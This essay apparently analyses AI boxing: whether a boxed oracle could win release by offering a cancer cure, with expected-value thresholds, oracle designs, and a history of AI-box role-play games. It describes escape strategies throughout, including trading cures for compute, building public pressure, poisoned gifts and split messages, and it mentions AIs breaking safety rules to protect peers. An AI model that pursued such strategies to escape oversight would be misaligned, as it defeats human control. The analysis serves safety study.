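An AI that only answers questions may have no goal that release would serve. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, makes this objection using a chess program as its example. The program searches through possible moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. More computing power lets it search further, but stealing a faster computer is not one of the moves it can consider. This seems right about chess programs, but an AI that could cure cancer would have to reason about cells, laboratories and patients, and so about the world that includes its own box.

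An AI that knows about the world still may not want anything from it. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky responded to the claim that an oracle AI would need no goals because it would "just answer questions". He argued that very few possible outputs are superintelligent answers, so the AI needs a powerful process to find them, with subgoals such as acquiring information and improving its own code. The need for information could give it a reason to get out, since internet access would help it find the best possible answer about cancer. But a process can find good answers without choosing them for their effects, as a calculator does with square roots. Yudkowsky's argument shows that an oracle must do a lot of optimizing, but not that it would care what happens after it answers.

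A boxed language model might also want release for a less logical reason, and ask to be let out simply because prisoners in stories do. Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, and people generally want to live and be free. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) warns that such models may pick up human drives, including self-preservation, by imitation. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this could explain "peer preservation", in which AIs break safety rules to protect other AIs although it does nothing for the user's goal.

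Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, thinks developers can avoid this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" with no persistent goals, which only estimates how likely answers are to be true. In the 2026 version, the training data mostly presents sentences as things people wrote, not as facts, so that the model learns to explain human wishes rather than adopt them. Training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after people read it. Earlier work on oracles tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, whereas Bengio and colleagues would train the AI inside the box so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

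Bengio and colleagues support this with a theorem. They group all the predictors that training could produce by how well they do on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply such a share. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, that chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards such errors, but they have not measured either number. They also say what the data labelling must achieve but don't give a finished procedure for it. The guarantee doesn't cover people who build an agent around the predictor or use it to do harm.

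Armstrong and O'Rourke make the much more pessimistic assumption that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, seeks reward, and has at least one message available that would get it out. In their other design, a "counterfactual" oracle, the system usually shuts the AI down with no reward before anybody reads the answer. Occasionally, at random, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the AI for accuracy. The AI can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating a reader.

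One test of this design used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Public forecasts changed the profits, so a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody saw but not for public ones, because it had learned to predict a world in which nobody read its forecasts. The design would be expensive to use in medicine, because the AI learns only from cases where its answer stays hidden. If the keepers ask whether a treatment will work, they must test the treatment in those cases to get useful answers, and each test could require a clinical trial.

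### Only the first yes counts

If an AI wants to get out, it can keep asking, and it needs to succeed only once. Suppose that each conversation carries the same chance *p* of release, independently of the others. The chance of a release within *n* conversations is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 conversations, that is about 63 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent, and about 10 per cent if *p* is 0.1 per cent. The chance passes one half after 69 conversations in the first case and 693 in the second, so careful keepers can delay a release but not permanently prevent it.

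In *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, Hippke and Learned (2018) consider an AI that arrives in a message from aliens and might offer a cure for cancer. They write that if its chance of escape in any single period is above zero, it "will be free at some point of time".

That follows only if *p* stays the same, or at least does not fall too fast. It may fall if gatekeepers learn from each attempt. Suppose that *p* starts at 1 per cent and halves with every conversation. The chances then add up to 2 per cent, and the AI's chance of ever getting out stays below that, however long it keeps talking. If *p* falls more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of 1 per cent, and so on, the total grows without limit and the AI is certain to get out eventually, but its chance of having done so reaches one half only after about 10³⁰ conversations. *p* might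 also rise, because an AI that gives good advice for a year earns trust, and gatekeepers get tired.

The conversations may not be independent either. A 1 per cent chance could mean that every gatekeeper gives in about once in a hundred conversations, or that one gatekeeper in a hundred gives in during the first conversation and the others never do. In the second case, a hundred conversations with one randomly chosen gatekeeper carry a total risk of 1 per cent, but one conversation each with a hundred gatekeepers carries a risk of 63 per cent. It would then be safer to keep one stubborn gatekeeper than to rotate the staff.

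Dependence can also help the AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine keepers who are confident that no five-bit message can do harm, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a ten-bit reply. The keepers get five bits from one oracle and five from another. If they can't verify the first half before they ask for the second, the two oracles might together send a dangerous ten-bit message, even though each conversation would have been safe by itself.

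Keepers can also limit *n*. A laboratory that asks a hundred questions, each with a 0.1 per cent risk of escape, and then switches the machine off has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding an escape. But it will be tempted to carry on, because the answers are the reason for having the AI, and the more useful they are, the more questions people will want to ask.

Whether a release is permanent depends on the AI. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people must align a dangerously capable AI on the "first critical try", because failure would leave nobody alive to try again. Keepers might catch a weaker AI after it got out. If they did so nine times in ten, a 1 per cent chance of release per conversation would mean a 0.1 per cent chance of permanent escape, and the risk of permanent escape after 100 conversations would be about 10 per cent instead of 63. The agents that broke containment in July 2026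 were weak enough that investigators were studying their behaviour in August. Keepers would be much less likely to catch an AI that could hide copies of itself around the world before anyone noticed.

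## Why the offer of a cure is hard to refuse

Gatekeepers who know that a release may be permanent will want a very good reason to allow one. A cure for cancer is about as good a reason as anyone could give. Writers who imagined such offers disagreed about how they would work. In one early story, the AI gets out without asking for anything in return.

### Gifts with no request attached

In June 2001, members of the SL4 mailing list, a forum about superintelligence, discussed whether people could build an effective jail for an AI. Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, imagined going into the box for thirty minutes without a key and telling the AI that he was about to fire eleven rounds through its processor. Carl Feynman replied that an AI is easy to hold if nobody ever intends to let it out. But a useful jail has to open at some point, and the keepers have to decide when.

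Feynman then told a story in which five people visit the AI in turn. The first leaves with stock tips that make him a billionaire, and the second with advice that reconciles her with her estranged husband. The third leaves with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the fourth with spiritual insights that bring peace of mind to thousands of troubled people, and the fifth with the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI never asks anyone to let it out and always seems very nice.

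Then the visitors start making requests on the AI's behalf. The billionaire offers five billion dollars to let the AI run a mutual fund. The wife wants it to counsel other couples by telephone, and the mathematician wants to write to it about further theorems. The guru's followers plan a peaceful vigil on the keepers' lawn. The pharmacologist asks the keepers to give the AI a brain scanner, a chemistry laboratory and some patients so it can develop drugs for other mental illnesses. Feynman asked whether, even if the keepers refuse them all, their board of directors will refuse too, or the government, or the system administrator who has walked off with a backup tape. Once the AI is out, it soon controls billions of dollars and has the trust of thousands of people. That is fine as long as it stays nice, but nobody can do anything about it if it doesn't.

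Feynman pointed out that the AI in his story doesn't need uncanny power over human minds. He thought such power was possible, but he knew that others doubted it, so he wanted an example that didn't rely on it. Every gift in the story is also what it appears to be. Keepers who test the schizophrenia pill will find that it cures schizophrenia, and the better it works, the more people will want the AI released.

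The story depends on rather careless keepers, who let five people leave with whatever the AI told them and talk about it freely. The secretive company that Brian Atkins described in 1998 could have sold the pill without saying where it came from. Most of the visitors also want services that the AI could provide without being released. The mathematician could correspond with it through the text channel, and an operator could read its advice to couples over the telephone. The pharmacologist's request is harder to meet without releasing it, because an AI that controls a chemistry laboratory is barely confined.

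### An offer for every kind of gatekeeper

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) wrote that an advanced oracle "can literally offer us the world". It could promise an end to poverty, hunger, war, disease and death, along with luxuries for whoever opens the box. It could also guess each person's weaknesses and find the argument that would make releasing it seem both moral and profitable to them.

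Armstrong thought that even altruism would be no defence. A bank can reduce the risk of bribery by hiring guards who don't care much about money, but a laboratory that chose kind gatekeepers would be hiring people who find it hard to let patients die.

An oracle can promise anything, whether or not it can deliver, so a gatekeeper may reasonably doubt its promises, especially the grandest ones. Cancer may have become a common example partly because a cure would matter enormously and still sounds like something science could achieve.

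Armstrong added that an oracle could hand over brilliant technology with an undetectable "poison pill" inside, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared to turn it off. Better inspection might expose the poison pill, but it doesn't help against Feynman's pill for schizophrenia, which has nothing wrong with it and helps the AI by making people grateful.

### Ten per cent more computing power

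Hippke and Learned imagined a much better box than Feynman's, for an AI that arrives in a message from aliens. The senders introduce themselves as friends and say that the message contains the galactic library, in the form of an AI that will learn the reader's language and answer questions. A small group inside a government keeps the message secret and runs the AI on a computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs they can set off remotely.

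The AI offers a cure for cancer in exchange for a 10 per cent increase in its computing capacity. Hippke and Learned think that accepting would appear rational. But the researchers would then have started to trade with the AI, and Hippke and Learned see "no clear limit" to such trade.

A small trade is also easier to agree on than a cure in exchange for release, which a gatekeeper may demand under the rules of Yudkowsky's role-play game. In that exchange, whoever acts first can be cheated, because the gatekeeper could keep the cure and refuse to open the box, or the AI could leave without delivering it. In a trade for 10 per cent more computing power, neither side loses much if the other cheats, and the keepers can take the extra computers back. After several honest trades, they may be willing to risk more.

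If every trade increases the AI's computing power by 10 per cent, the AI has more than twice its original power after eight trades, more than ten times after 25, and more than a hundred times after 49. Each trade may still look sensible by itself. Suppose the AI has a one in ten chance of being misaligned, and the first trade gives a misaligned AI a one in a thousand chance of escaping and killing all 8.2 billion people. That trade would kill 820,000 people on average. If it provides a treatment that saves a million people, it is worth making.

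Suppose also that every treatment saves a million people, but that the risk grows by a tenth with each trade, as the computing power does. The second trade causes 902,000 deaths on average and the third about 992,000, so both are still worth making. The fourth causes about 1.09 million, so the keepers should refuse it. But the fourth request looks just like the third, and by then three new treatments and no accidents have made the keepers confident.

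The cure itself may be dangerous. Hippke and Learned ask whether people should build nanobots (microscopic machines) from the AI's blueprints and release them into the world without understanding how they work. A rule against bargaining with the AI would not protect its keepers from this danger, because the AI could hand over the blueprints and ask for nothing in return.

In Hippke and Learned's most personal example, the AI talks at night to a guard whose daughter is dying of cancer and offers him the cure for a "small price", which they don't specify. Even if every guard refuses to free the AI, whistle-blowers may tell the public about it, and a cult may form around its promise to cure cancer. Hippke and Learned doubt that a democratic government could resist a majority that wanted the AI free. They don't expect a dictatorship to contain it forever either, since dictatorships eventually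 fall.

"Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible" argues that a complex message from aliens could not be made safe with certainty. Hippke and Learned still "strongly encourage" people to read a message if one arrives, because they think the risk is very small and the potential benefit very large. A gatekeeper offered a cure for cancer has to weigh the same two things.

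### What release is worth

Suppose a gatekeeper counts only lives. Releasing a safe AI brings a benefit *B*, releasing a misaligned one brings a loss *L*, and the gatekeeper thinks the AI is misaligned with probability *p*. The expected gain from release is (1 − *p*)*B* and the expected loss is *pL*, so the gain is larger if *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*).

For *B*, suppose a safe AI would cure all cancer 20 years sooner than people would without its release. At about 10 million cancer deaths a year, that saves 200 million lives. Take *L* to be everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people. The threshold is then about 2.4 per cent. The International Agency for Research on Cancer gives 9.8 million deaths for 2024 in *Global cancer statistics 2024* (2026), which lowers *B* to 196 million and the threshold to about 2.3 per cent. On these numbers, a gatekeeper who puts the chance that the AI is misaligned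 at 2 per cent should let it out, but one who puts it at 2.5 per cent should not.

The threshold moves a great deal if the assumptions change:

| Assumption | *B* (lives) | *L* (lives) | Release pays if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cure comes 20 years sooner, with deaths at the 2024 level | 196 million | 8.2 billion | 2.3% |
| The same, but cancer deaths rise as projected | 270 million | 8.2 billion | 3.2% |
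| The AI prevents all deaths for 20 years | 1.2 billion | 8.2 billion | 13% |
| The cure comes only 10 years sooner | 98 million | 8.2 billion | 1.2% |
| The AI could deliver the cure from inside the box, two years later | 19.6 million | 8.2 billion | 0.24% |
| The loss includes future people, 100 times as many lives in all | 196 million | 820 billion | 0.024% |

UICC's *IARC releases GLOBOCAN 2024* (2026) projects that cancer deaths will reach 17.5 million a year by 2050 on current trends. The table uses this projection, assumes a steady rise, and covers the 20 years from 2027. The third row is for Armstrong's grander offer, a world without death, and counts roughly 60 million deaths a year from all causes.

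The ten-year row matters because people may cure cancer soon without releasing the AI. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told investors in November 2026 that cancer would be a relic of the past in less than a decade, and that Germany's former health minister called this impossible. If Amodei is right, releasing the AI can bring the cure forward by less than ten years.

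The last row counts future people only in the loss. If people would have cured cancer anyway after 20 years, later generations gain nothing from the release, but they would never be born if a misaligned AI killed their ancestors. If nobody would ever have found a cure, *B* would grow with the number of future people. IARC estimates that about one man in nine and one woman in 13 die of cancer, so over many generations *B* would be nearly a tenth of *L*, and the threshold would be about 9 per cent.

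Counting lives also treats all deaths as equal, although many people who die of cancer are old. If a cure gave each person it saved another 15 years, and a catastrophe took 40 years from the average person, the threshold would drop from 2.3 to about 0.9 per cent. A gatekeeper who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one should set it lower still.

An AI could press its gatekeeper to hurry by pointing out that cancer kills more than 26,000 people a day, according to WHO (2026), the United Nations health agency. If releasing the AI would bring the cure sooner, each day of delay would mean that many more deaths. But 26,000 people are about one in 315,000 of the world's population. A day of checking would therefore save more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of the AI killing everyone by more than one in 315,000. A year of checking would do so if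 it lowered that chance by more than about 0.12 percentage points.

The guard with the dying daughter may see the choice differently. If he cares only about her, he has nothing to lose by releasing the AI, because she will die anyway if he refuses. Release then looks worthwhile to him unless he is certain that the AI is misaligned. If he also has a wife and a son, and cares equally about all four members of the family, himself included, but about nobody else, then *B* is one life and *L* is three, so his threshold is 25 per cent.

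Altruism is therefore a better defence than Armstrong allowed. A gatekeeper who cares equally about everyone should refuse at any *p* above 2.3 per cent, while this father would take a risk ten times as great. The AI's keepers could reasonably bar anyone with a seriously ill relative from the night shift. But altruism won't protect them if the gatekeeper underestimates *p*, and the AI may be able to influence that estimate even if it cannot change what the gatekeeper cares about.

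One gatekeeper's mistake about *p* is also enough to release the AI. Suppose 20 people can each open the box, the true chance of misalignment is well above the threshold, and each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of estimating it below the threshold. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is about 64 per cent. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everybody, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

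### What the offer reveals about the AI

The offer can help the gatekeeper to estimate *p* only if safe and misaligned AIs differ in how likely they are to make it. Let *s* be the chance that a safe AI would make the offer, and *m* the chance that a misaligned one would. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the AI is misaligned after it makes the offer is *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*s*). If *s* and *m* are equal, this equals *p*. A gatekeeper who saw a 10 per cent chance of misalignment before the offer should still see 10 per cent after it, however moving the offer was.

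The concealment premise therefore means that *s* and *m* are roughly equal for any message a misaligned AI would choose to send. That seems plausible if the misaligned AI can imitate a safe one well, but they needn't be equal for every message. If a misaligned AI is twice as likely as a safe one to offer a cure in exchange for release, a gatekeeper who started at 2 per cent should move to about 3.9 per cent. That is above the 2.3 per cent threshold, so the gatekeeper should now refuse.

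Developers might try to make the two numbers differ by training their AI never to ask for release and to leave that decision entirely to people. If the training worked on every safe AI, a request for release would prove that something had gone wrong. But a misaligned AI that knew about the training would not ask. Feynman's AI never asked either, so its keepers could learn nothing from its silence.

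Good behaviour lowers *p* only if some misaligned AIs would have behaved worse. Suppose the chance of misalignment starts at 10 per cent, and half of all misaligned AIs would give themselves away during a long trial, while the other half never would. If the AI doesn't give itself away, the chance falls to about 5.3 per cent, which is still more than twice the threshold. Extending the trial can't lower it further, because the only misaligned AIs left are those that would never give themselves away.

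To get from 10 per cent to 2.3 per cent, the keepers would need evidence nearly five times as likely to come from a safe AI as from a misaligned one. If they count future people as in the table, they would need evidence about 465 times as likely.

Armstrong discusses two tests that might supply such evidence. In one, the keepers could leave out something the oracle wants but is forbidden to take, such as extra computing resources. He thinks this test is useful early in an oracle's development but almost useless against a superintelligence. He compares it to the apple in the Garden of Eden, which tests Adam and Eve only while they are too foolish to recognize an obvious trap.

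His other test puts the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate. A lie will succeed only if they all tell the same one, which is unlikely if their motives differ and none of them knows what the others want. The test might work well for a question with a long answer, such as how a drug affects a tumour, because there are many ways to lie about it. It works much worse for the question that matters most to the gatekeeper, which is whether the first oracle is safe. The only possible lie may be "yes", and dishonest oracles could all give that answer without coordinating.

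### Taking the cure and keeping the box shut

A sensible gatekeeper might accept the cure and refuse to release the AI. This is a very good answer if the AI already has a finished cure, because it can write the formula on the terminal and the gatekeepers can make the drug without giving anything in return.

The AI could withhold the formula until it was freed, but it would then be letting thousands of people die every day to improve its bargaining position. A safe AI would be unlikely to do that. If a misaligned AI is ten times as likely to do so, a gatekeeper who initially put the chance of misalignment at 2 per cent should raise that estimate to about 17 per cent. The gatekeeper therefore has a good reason to refuse in the simplest version of the story, where the AI has the cure and will trade it for freedom.

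A clever misaligned AI would do better to say that the cure is unfinished and that it needs data or experiments from outside, as a safe AI might also say. The keepers can still offer to fetch the data and run the experiments themselves. This would take longer, but the only lives lost would be those that release would have saved during the delay. If the delay is two years, the threshold falls to 0.24 per cent, as in the table, and the AI would have to seem very safe before anyone should let it out.

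Keepers who accept cures may find it harder to keep refusing release. Armstrong suggests resetting the oracle after every run, which would stop it from forming some kinds of long-term plan. A reset AI couldn't remember its earlier trades or build on them, but its keepers and anyone it had cured would remember. Feynman's AI might not need a memory, because the same crowd would gather without one if the AI gave each visitor something wonderful and never asked for anything.

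Testing the cure doesn't solve the problem either. A trial may miss rare or late harms, and even if it shows that the treatment works, it can't show why the AI offered it. A misaligned AI that expects a trial has a good reason to offer something that will pass, and a real cure may be no harder for it to produce than a fake one. If safe and misaligned AIs would both supply a real cure, a successful trial doesn't help the gatekeeper tell which kind of AI is in the box.

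The keepers would learn more by testing many answers. Armstrong proposes giving the oracle only questions that people could answer with enough time, and then thoroughly checking perhaps a thousand of its answers. The keepers must pick these at random after the oracle has answered, so that it can't guess which ones they will check. If 0.3 per cent of its answers were bad, a thousand random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the keepers find none, they can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3 per cent.

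But people may be unable to find a cure for cancer themselves in any reasonable time. And an AI that answers every question honestly because it hopes to be released would pass every test. The tests show only how it behaves while its keepers can still switch it off, but the gatekeeper needs to know how it would behave once released.

### Whether a boxed AI could find a cure

All of this assumes the AI could have a cure to offer. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy group, disputes the general belief that superintelligence would cure cancer. She argues that a lack of intelligence is not the main obstacle. She cites estimates that medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s but only 73 days by 2020. Over the same decades, drug approvals in the United States stayed roughly flat. The five-year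 survival rate for oesophageal cancer, which killed her father, rose only from 20 to 21.9 per cent in 14 years.

Javorsky thinks that AI does best where the rules are complete and feedback is immediate, as in chess, and that medicine has neither. In Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, an interview about the essay, she says that people who catch COVID-19 show symptoms within about ten days, so a vaccine trial can produce results quickly, but most cancer trials have to follow patients for five or six years. Mice are a poor substitute for patients, because more than 90 per cent of treatments that work in mice fail in people.

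She gives a similar account of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins and AI's best-known success in biology. It learned from a database of known structures that scientists around the world had filled over decades. No comparable database exists for cancer patients. Trey Ideker, who leads a publicly funded cancer research programme, told Fortune (2025) that AI and big data could make a "massive dent" in cancer within eight years, but that AI alone would not solve it.

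Javorsky's figures on medical knowledge are weak evidence about a superintelligence, because having more medical literature is different from having a more intelligent reader. A mind that could take in all of the literature might notice connections that thousands of specialists had missed, and might choose much better experiments and so need fewer of them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus finds her case for reforming drug development convincing, but thinks that beating cancer will also take deeper forms of AI that reason better about chemistry, physics and biology.

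Her argument about trials is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on how clever the AI is. Somebody has to give the treatment to patients and wait for the result. In principle an AI could predict that result by simulating the body, but she says that simulating one minute of a person's biology would be infeasible even if computer chips covered the Earth. If a shortcut exists, people would still have to check its predictions against real patients before relying on them.

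An offer of one certain cure for all cancers is more suspicious than most. Cancer is a large family of diseases, and tumours differ from patient to patient and even from one part of a tumour to another. An AI that claims such a cure without ever having had access to a laboratory either knows far more biology than humans do or is not telling the truth. An honest AI would more likely say that it had some promising candidates and needed to know how they performed.

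Current models can produce candidates of this kind. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests across five targets found evidence that the designs attached as intended. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so such designs can be a useful start. A whole design fits in a text message, so a boxed AI could send one out through its channel.

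A protein that attaches to its target in a laboratory may still do nothing for a patient or even harm one. OpenAI also needed laboratory tests to find out whether its designs attached at all. A boxed AI could therefore plausibly supply good ideas for treatments, perhaps much better than people would have had, but it probably couldn't supply a finished cure without learning what happened when people tried the treatments.

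An AI that offers to cure cancer has a convincing reason to ask for access to a laboratory. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes AI's slower progress in biology than in mathematics or physics to the need for real-world lab work. An honest AI that wanted to cure cancer would have to ask for experiments, so a gatekeeper can't treat the request as a sign of bad intentions. Feynman's pharmacologist made the same request on the AI's behalf in 2001, and it was reasonable by the standards of medical research.

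But the need for trials also reduces what a release could achieve. Suppose a released AI would need one year to design a treatment, a boxed one working through human assistants would need two, and trials would then take six years either way. Release would bring the cure forward by only one year and save 9.8 million lives, which puts the threshold at about 0.12 per cent. To save more time, the AI would have to speed up the trials as well. It might then ask for patient records, money and the cooperation of hundreds of hospitals, and keepers who had been willing to lend it a laboratory would have to decide whether to grant those too.

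## The AI-box experiment and what it shows

A gatekeeper may decide beforehand to refuse release because it isn't worth the risk, and still give in once the AI starts talking. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky devised a game, the AI-box experiment, to test whether this can happen. Two people, one playing a boxed AI and the other playing the gatekeeper, talk by text for at least two hours.

### The claims and the rules

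*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) begins with an imagined argument that continues the 1998 mailing-list debate. One person proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware until its programmers are convinced it is safe. The other replies that an AI well beyond human ability would convince them to let it out, however good the hardware, because "humans are not secure". The first person cannot imagine anything that even such an AI could say to change their mind, since they can always say no. The second offers to play the AI and to pay $10 if the box stays shut.

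A human opponent can test someone's claim that nothing could persuade them to let an AI out, because it is a claim about their own mind rather than a prediction about an AI that doesn't exist. When a reader asked what the game would prove, Yudkowsky replied that people kept telling him nothing could convince them if they didn't want to be convinced, and that he wanted to show them they were wrong. His policy in 2002 was to play only with people who said this and who also wanted to use a box to contain a real AI.

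The AI player may lie, but may not offer the gatekeeper money or threaten them outside the game. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time, but may drop out of character and may resist with good arguments, bad arguments or plain refusal. The gatekeeper may leave when the time is up, but the AI player can still win while the gatekeeper stays. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

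The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper releases it voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. Nor does persuading the gatekeeper to accept a complicated blueprint or grant a restricted internet connection, even though a real AI could use either to escape. In one later game, a gatekeeper gave the AI the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and let it release nanobots of its own design into the atmosphere, and still won. The rules therefore exclude escapes through Trojan gifts or the kind of helpful advice that freed Vinge's prisoner. Yudkowsky thought that people who played it as an ordinary role-playing game, with a fair chance for both sides, should probably allow such escapes.

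### A cure that works because a player says it does

Since a human cannot cure cancer, the rules let the AI player pretend to. In Yudkowsky's example, if the gatekeeper refuses to open the box without a cure for cancer, the AI player may type "Okay, here's a cure for cancer", and both players must then assume that the AI has really supplied one. The gatekeeper may not say that the cure killed all the patients unless the AI player has decided that it did.

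The AI player also supplies the result of every other test. If the gatekeeper examines the AI's source code, the AI player describes what the gatekeeper sees, because the AI is assumed to be advanced enough to disguise its own thoughts. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed.

Without such rules, a gatekeeper could win every game by demanding something that no human could provide. But the rules also remove two of the hardest questions about a real offer, whether the AI can deliver the cure and whether anybody can check it. The AI player can complete a six-year clinical trial by typing one line, and can choose the result. If a gatekeeper releases the AI in return for a cure, this shows at most that a person might accept such an offer if they had no doubts about the cure.

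However, a reader of one game report pointed out that the gatekeeper can take the cure and still keep the box shut. This was also the sensible reply to the simplest real offer.

In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage describes a 2013 game against a gatekeeper called Alexei. They reversed the original rule and let Alexei control the facts, because he feared that an AI player who controlled them could win too easily. If the AI player mentioned the people who died every day that the box stayed shut, Alexei could declare that nobody dies in the game's world. He kept the box shut for two and a half hours, and said afterwards that he would have lost under the original rules. That is only one player's opinion about a game he didn't play, but an offer is surely harder to refuse when the gatekeeper can't dispute that it is real.

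Only the players know whether a cure came up in the 2002 games. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules after both games had finished, and the players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. He says he followed the AI player's restrictions anyway, and wished he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules earlier.

### Who won

Nathan Russell let Yudkowsky out in March 2002, with $10 at stake. David McFadzean had heard about that game and was still convinced that it wouldn't happen to him. He let Yudkowsky out in July, with $20 at stake, after a game that ran past the two-hour minimum and lasted about four hours, as Yudkowsky remembered it.

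People then began to offer Yudkowsky much larger sums, up to $5,000, if he could get out. He thought they seemed curious rather than truly convinced that no AI could persuade them, but the money tempted him. He played three more games, won the first, lost the other two, and stopped. *AI-box experiment*, a hostile wiki article, criticizes his official page for still listing only the two early wins. It also quotes Russell Wallace, one of the two gatekeepers who beat him. Wallace had treated release as a serious question, but "at no point was I on the verge of doing it".

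Other people have played the game since. Justin Corwin played the largest series, with 26 games as the AI, no time limit, and opponents he had approached himself. According to Bloom and Multicore, he and Yudkowsky each got out in many of their games but not all. The table lists Yudkowsky's games and several that other players described individually.

| AI player | Gatekeeper | Year | Money at stake | Outcome |
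|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | 2002 | $10 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | 2002 | $20 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | Three people | After 2002 | Up to $5,000 | One release, two refusals |
| Tuxedage | Leotal | 2013 | Not stated | Refused |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | 2013 | Not stated | AI player conceded |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | 2013 | $40 | Released |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | 2013 | $750 | Refused |
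| Tuxedage | Anonymous | 2013 | $750 | Refused |
| pinkgothic | Tarwedge | 2015 | Not stated | Released |
| Double | DaemonicSigil | 2022 | None | AI player forfeited |
| Ra | Datawitch | 2024 | None | Released |

SoundLogic was an experienced gatekeeper who had won all his previous games. He first put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 1 per cent, then raised it to 10 per cent after hearing about earlier games. Tuxedage gave the proceeds to charity and let Leotal read the log, to reduce suspicion that the players had faked the result. Leotal confirmed that they had followed the rules.

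pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, describes a win against a gatekeeper who had put the AI's chance at 0 per cent. He released it after two hours and 32 minutes. By the time limit the players had agreed on, he had already won two minutes earlier, but he hadn't looked at the clock. Both players agreed to publish the log, although they had to reconstruct part of it from memory. A third person reviewed the game and accepted the win, but worried that the agreed backstory, in which competent people had built the AI, might have made the gatekeeper too trusting.

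The AI player in the 2022 game gave up after running out of ideas. Double (2022) reports in *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* that the gatekeeper guessed the same approach would have beaten about 15 per cent of the forum's members. In the 2024 game, the gatekeeper had at first dismissed the challenge because losing seemed impossible. Datawitch (2024), in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, describes feeling as if at the end of "a social marathon" after about four hours.

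### How far the numbers can be trusted

Yudkowsky won three of five games, which is too small a sample to estimate his long-run win rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 15 to 95 per cent. A player who would win only 15 per cent of games in the long run still has about one chance in 40 of winning at least three out of five, and a player who would win 95 per cent has about the same chance of winning no more than three.

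Yudkowsky lost only when the stakes were high, which suggests that money makes gatekeepers harder to persuade. But if the stakes made no difference, both losses would still fall among the three high-stakes games 30 per cent of the time. The gatekeeper who lost the first of those games later said he had intended not to care about the money, because he was curious about Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win, whether money or status. His view fits the results, but he formed it after seeing them.

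The gatekeepers weren't a random sample either. Yudkowsky chose his first opponents for their confidence, so they might have been unusually stubborn or unusually bad at judging their own stubbornness. Most players also came from a small community that enjoys arguing about AI and prides itself on following arguments where they lead. One reader of a game report suspected that such people give in because they take arguments too seriously, and thought the general population was less prone to this. Corwin approached the gatekeepers for his series himself, which might have avoided part of this problem, but this is hard to judge without a full account of whom he asked.

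In the table, the AI player wins six games out of 13, or about 46 per cent. That probably overstates how often AI players win. A gatekeeper who says no for two hours has little to write about, and several readers of Datawitch's report mentioned easy wins they had never written up. The table also leaves out SoundLogic's earlier victories and the game with the nanobots. Suppose AI players win one game in ten, and players report every such win but only one gatekeeper victory in five. Of 100 games, people would then hear about 10 wins for the AI and 18 for the gatekeeper, and the AI would seem to win 36 per cent of the time. Tuxedage, who won as the AI once, wrote that wins for the AI are the exception.

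One reader of Datawitch's report was willing to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could make him open the box, and a second offered similar odds. Anyone with more than a one-in-eleven chance of winning should expect to profit from such a bet. The first reader predicted that nobody would accept. Even if he was right, a skilled player might have declined simply because the game is so unpleasant. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage both disliked what playing the AI did to them, and Tuxedage raised his fee to $3,000 per game, plus another $3,000 for a win, hoping that nobody would pay it.

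### Secret games with nothing at stake

Secrecy is the most obvious weakness in the evidence. Yudkowsky kept the conversations private because he didn't want readers to decide they would not have been convinced. This is a reasonable worry. After pinkgothic published her log, one reader immediately wrote that he would never have done what her gatekeeper did, although he thought the log showed that somebody would.

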